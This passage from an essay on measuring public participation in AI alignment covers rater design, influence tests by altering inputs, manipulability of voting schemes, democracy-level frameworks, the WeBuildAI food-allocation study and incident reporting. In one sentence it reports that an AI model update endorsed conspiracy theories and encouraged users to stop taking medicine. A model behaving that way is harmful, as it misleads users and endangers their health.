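To get an outside view of the result, the developer can show pairs of replies, in random order, to people who had no part in either version and don't know where the replies came from. The developer should tell each reviewer what to judge. For example, pharmacists could check the doses, and people with epilepsy who were not on the panel could say whether they would know what to do after reading the reply at night.

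Raters also need to be able to choose neither reply. In a workshop reported in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), residents compared images of public spaces. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the model trained on local preferences, 300 favoured the original model and 1,100 were neutral. Residents therefore chose the trained model in 70% of the judgements where they had a preference, but in only a third of all judgements. A developer could truthfully publish either percentage, so it should publish all three counts.

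The average can hide a group for whom the chatbot works badly, which is a reason to report the worst-off group's result as well. But that result can be low by chance. If a developer divides 500 raters into 20 groups of 25 whose true average opinions are identical, the lowest group will typically still score about 9 points below the mean (again with a standard deviation of 25). The developer should name the groups before it sees any ratings, recruit extra people from small groups, and retest any group that seems to do badly.

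Predictions of what people think tend to be worst for people with unusual views, which is a drawback of having an AI model predict the views of people in small groups, even though it would be cheaper than asking them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that predict individual annotators' judgements and found that they did better for people who agreed with other annotators. More data from a particular person made no significant difference, so asking Ana more questions might not help.

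### Changing the input

The developer can measure participants' influence by changing what they said and rerunning the rest of the process. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The researchers remove one piece of information from a model's input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes, whether or not it is correct. They take several answers each time because a model's answers to the same question can vary by chance.

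Suppose a developer uses an AI model to turn a panel's discussion into a rule about whether a chatbot may state doses. Given the real transcripts, the model drafts a rule that allows doses in 17 of 20 runs. The developer then edits the transcripts so that supporters and opponents swap sides. If the draft now allows doses in only 4 of 20 runs, the panel strongly influenced the draft. If it still allows them in 16, the model would have written much the same rule whatever the panel said.

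People's opinions can also push a result away from what they asked for. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) counts such "backfiring" separately when it measures how AI models influence one another. A developer should also count it separately when measuring the influence of people's opinions, because shifts towards and away from what they asked for could otherwise cancel out.

Measuring influence by removing one person at a time can be misleading. In a vote of 70 to 30, no single person's absence changes the result, so no one appears to have had any influence. Yet removing 41 members of the majority would reverse the result. The developer therefore needs to change the views of whole groups as well as individuals.

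The rerun should include the staff who decide what to adopt, since the most popular requests failed at OpenAI's review stage. A company could give the real draft to one team of reviewers and the altered draft to another, without saying which is which. With only two teams, a difference might come from the reviewers themselves, so repeating this with several drafts would be better. Training a full model on each version would be expensive, but a smaller model might be enough to show whether the difference in wording affects behaviour.

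The same equipment can simulate strategic participants. Starting from people's honest answers, the developer can search for the lie that would help one person most, then for the best lie that a tenth of the panel could tell together. It should report how much the liars gain, measured by their honest preferences, and how much everyone else loses. Anthis and colleagues found that the obvious lie is not always the best one. In their simulated budget debates, AI agents had more influence when they stated their person's preferences as numbers, but exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. This advantage is unrelated to honesty, and organisers could remove it by rotating the speaking order.

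### Scoring five schemes

The table applies four of the measures to five schemes, using the earlier findings on voting rules, repeated panels, minorities and misreporting. The ratings are rough judgements, and a high rating for manipulability is bad. They assume that an honest organiser has already chosen the participants and the options, and that people vote on one question at a time, except under the proportional rule, which fills several places in a constitution.

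| Scheme | Influence | Stability | Minority protection | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged reward model | Medium: every comparison affects the scores, but so does the choice of pairs | Medium: large samples reduce chance, but a new mix of pairs can change the winner | Low: a minority may win, but nothing guarantees it | High: a group can sink a rival by ranking it last |
| Majority vote between two options | High for the majority: if enough of them switch, the result changes | High if opinion is lopsided, low if it is close | None: 51% can win every time | None: a false vote helps only the option the voter likes less |
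| Random dictatorship | Equal: every ballot has the same chance of deciding | Low: the same ballots can give different results | Medium: a group's chance matches its size, but it may still lose | None: a lie can only hurt the person who tells it |
| Proportional rule | High for groups big enough to earn a place | Medium: most places are secure, but a few votes can decide the last one | High for sizable groups that agree, none for tiny ones | Medium: people can gain by hiding support for a sure winner |
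| Developer-written rules | None, unless staff choose to listen | High: no panel can change the text, though staff can | Uncertain: it depends on what staff decide to protect | None through ballots, though people can lobby staff |

Under proportional approval voting, someone who hides their support for a principle that will win anyway gets more say over the remaining places.

The table has no column for outcome quality because outcomes depend on the voters as well as the voting rule. A majority vote may produce a good policy on doses if the voters know about overdoses, but a dangerous one if they have just read a false news story.

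### What existing frameworks measure

Some frameworks measure how much power an organisation gives to the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose six Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars:

- At level 0, the organisation decides alone.
- At level 1, the public's recommendations inform its decision.
- At level 2, the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the organisation rejects or amends it by a procedure or criteria it set in advance.
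- At level 3, the result is binding.
- At level 4, certain events, such as the release of a new model, automatically start a binding process.
- At level 5, the public process also determines when and how to hold such processes.

They say Anthropic's 2023 public constitution was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how to edit, accept or reject the results, and level 3 if the company had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's 2025 survey also fits level 1.

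A level describes formal power, which can differ from influence. A panel with binding power might choose the rule that staff would have written anyway, while an advisory panel might persuade staff to change their rule. A high level also does not guarantee that a decision is good or that the process is representative. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 when it decides on individual posts on the company's platforms, because those decisions are binding, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore add a Democratic System Card, a set of questions such as whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the organisation can bind itself to the result.

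The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) has a simpler scale with five steps, each with its own promise: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At "involve", for example, organisers promise to explain how people's input influenced the decision, and at "empower" they promise, "We will implement what you decide." *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) used the scale to examine government consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which received 510, 326 and 73 comments, and found that officials did not appear to respond to what people told them. An evaluator can compare the promises with what the organiser did, but an organiser can keep a promise to consult without changing anything.

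Few projects have measured both how people felt about a process and what it produced. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did so in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a study with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Twenty-three staff, volunteers, donors and recipients each helped build a small computer model of their own views on who should get donations. For every donation, these models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. The votes were weighted, and the three staff members together held 46% of them.

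In interviews, all the participants said the organisation's openness to different groups had made the system seem fairer. One volunteer still called the system fair but trusted the organisation less after learning that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's original allocations.

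| | Staff | Participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same number of donations, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |

These results are better evidence of outcome quality than the interviews could be, but they don't show that participation caused the improvement. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand and tended to remember places they had recently helped. A computer might have spread the food more evenly even if two managers had written its rules, and random allocation scored 32 for inequality. Lee and colleagues could have separated the effect of participation from that of automation by also testing a system built only from the staff's models. Because everyone they interviewed had taken part, the study has no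 comparison group for perceived fairness. Lee and colleagues also argue that participants could hardly ever gain by misreporting, since each model votes on many unpredictable decisions, but they left testing this to later work.

All these methods can miss problems that nobody thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people who use or are affected by an AI system report problems after its release, and having somebody look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the reports later helped show that the extra risk was mainly among younger men.

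AI companies already respond to some complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o about a week after release because users had complained on social media that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. But Dai and colleagues point out that those failures were easy to share, and that a problem that affects only a few users may never attract such attention. For example, if the chatbot keeps sending Ana to a pharmacy that is closed on Sundays, her complaint is unlikely to spread widely.

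Reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because some people report more readily than others and a group can coordinate to submit many reports. They are more useful as signs that something needs checking. Fifty complaints about closed pharmacies, for example, should lead the developer to test a random sample of replies. But Dai and colleagues warn that developers have no obligation to act on such findings. Dai and colleagues also know of no reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

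### Minimum standards or a single score?

If a developer combines all these results into one number, people who see only that number can't tell how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose one scheme scores 90 out of 100 on each of satisfaction, stability and resistance to manipulation but 10 on minority protection, while another scores 65 on everything. If the measures count equally, the first scheme wins by 70 to 65. If minority protection counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, the first scheme loses by 58 to 65.

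A single score also lets a developer make up for a bad result with a pleasant process. No amount of satisfaction with the process should compensate for a chatbot that withholds urgent medical help. Good results should not compensate for a lack of legitimacy either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that regulators should treat legitimacy and alignment as separate goals, partly because social media companies made useful products without gaining public acceptance of their power over what people see.

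Minimum standards prevent such trades. With a minimum of 40 on every measure, the first scheme would fail. But a scheme that scores 39 would also fail while one that scores 41 would pass, even if the margin of error is 5 points. It can also be impossible to meet every minimum at once. None of the five schemes in the table, for example, both guarantees a place to every sizable minority and removes every chance to gain by lying. And a developer that sets its minimums after seeing the results can choose ones that its scheme meets.

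A reasonable compromise is to set a few minimums in advance, where good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure, and to publish the remaining results separately. The minimums might require that the chatbot never withholds urgent help, that organisers tell participants truthfully how much power they have, and that a scheme presented as the public's choice passes the altered-input test. People can then argue openly about how much stability to give up for more minority protection.

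The minimums can also depend on how much power a scheme has. For Ovadya and colleagues, a weak point, such as an unrepresentative panel, limits how much authority an organisation should hand over, because the organisation could otherwise bind itself to a badly made decision. A panel recruited through a single job website could reasonably advise a developer on how its chatbot greets people, but the developer should want much stronger evidence before promising to adopt that panel's rule on medicine doses.
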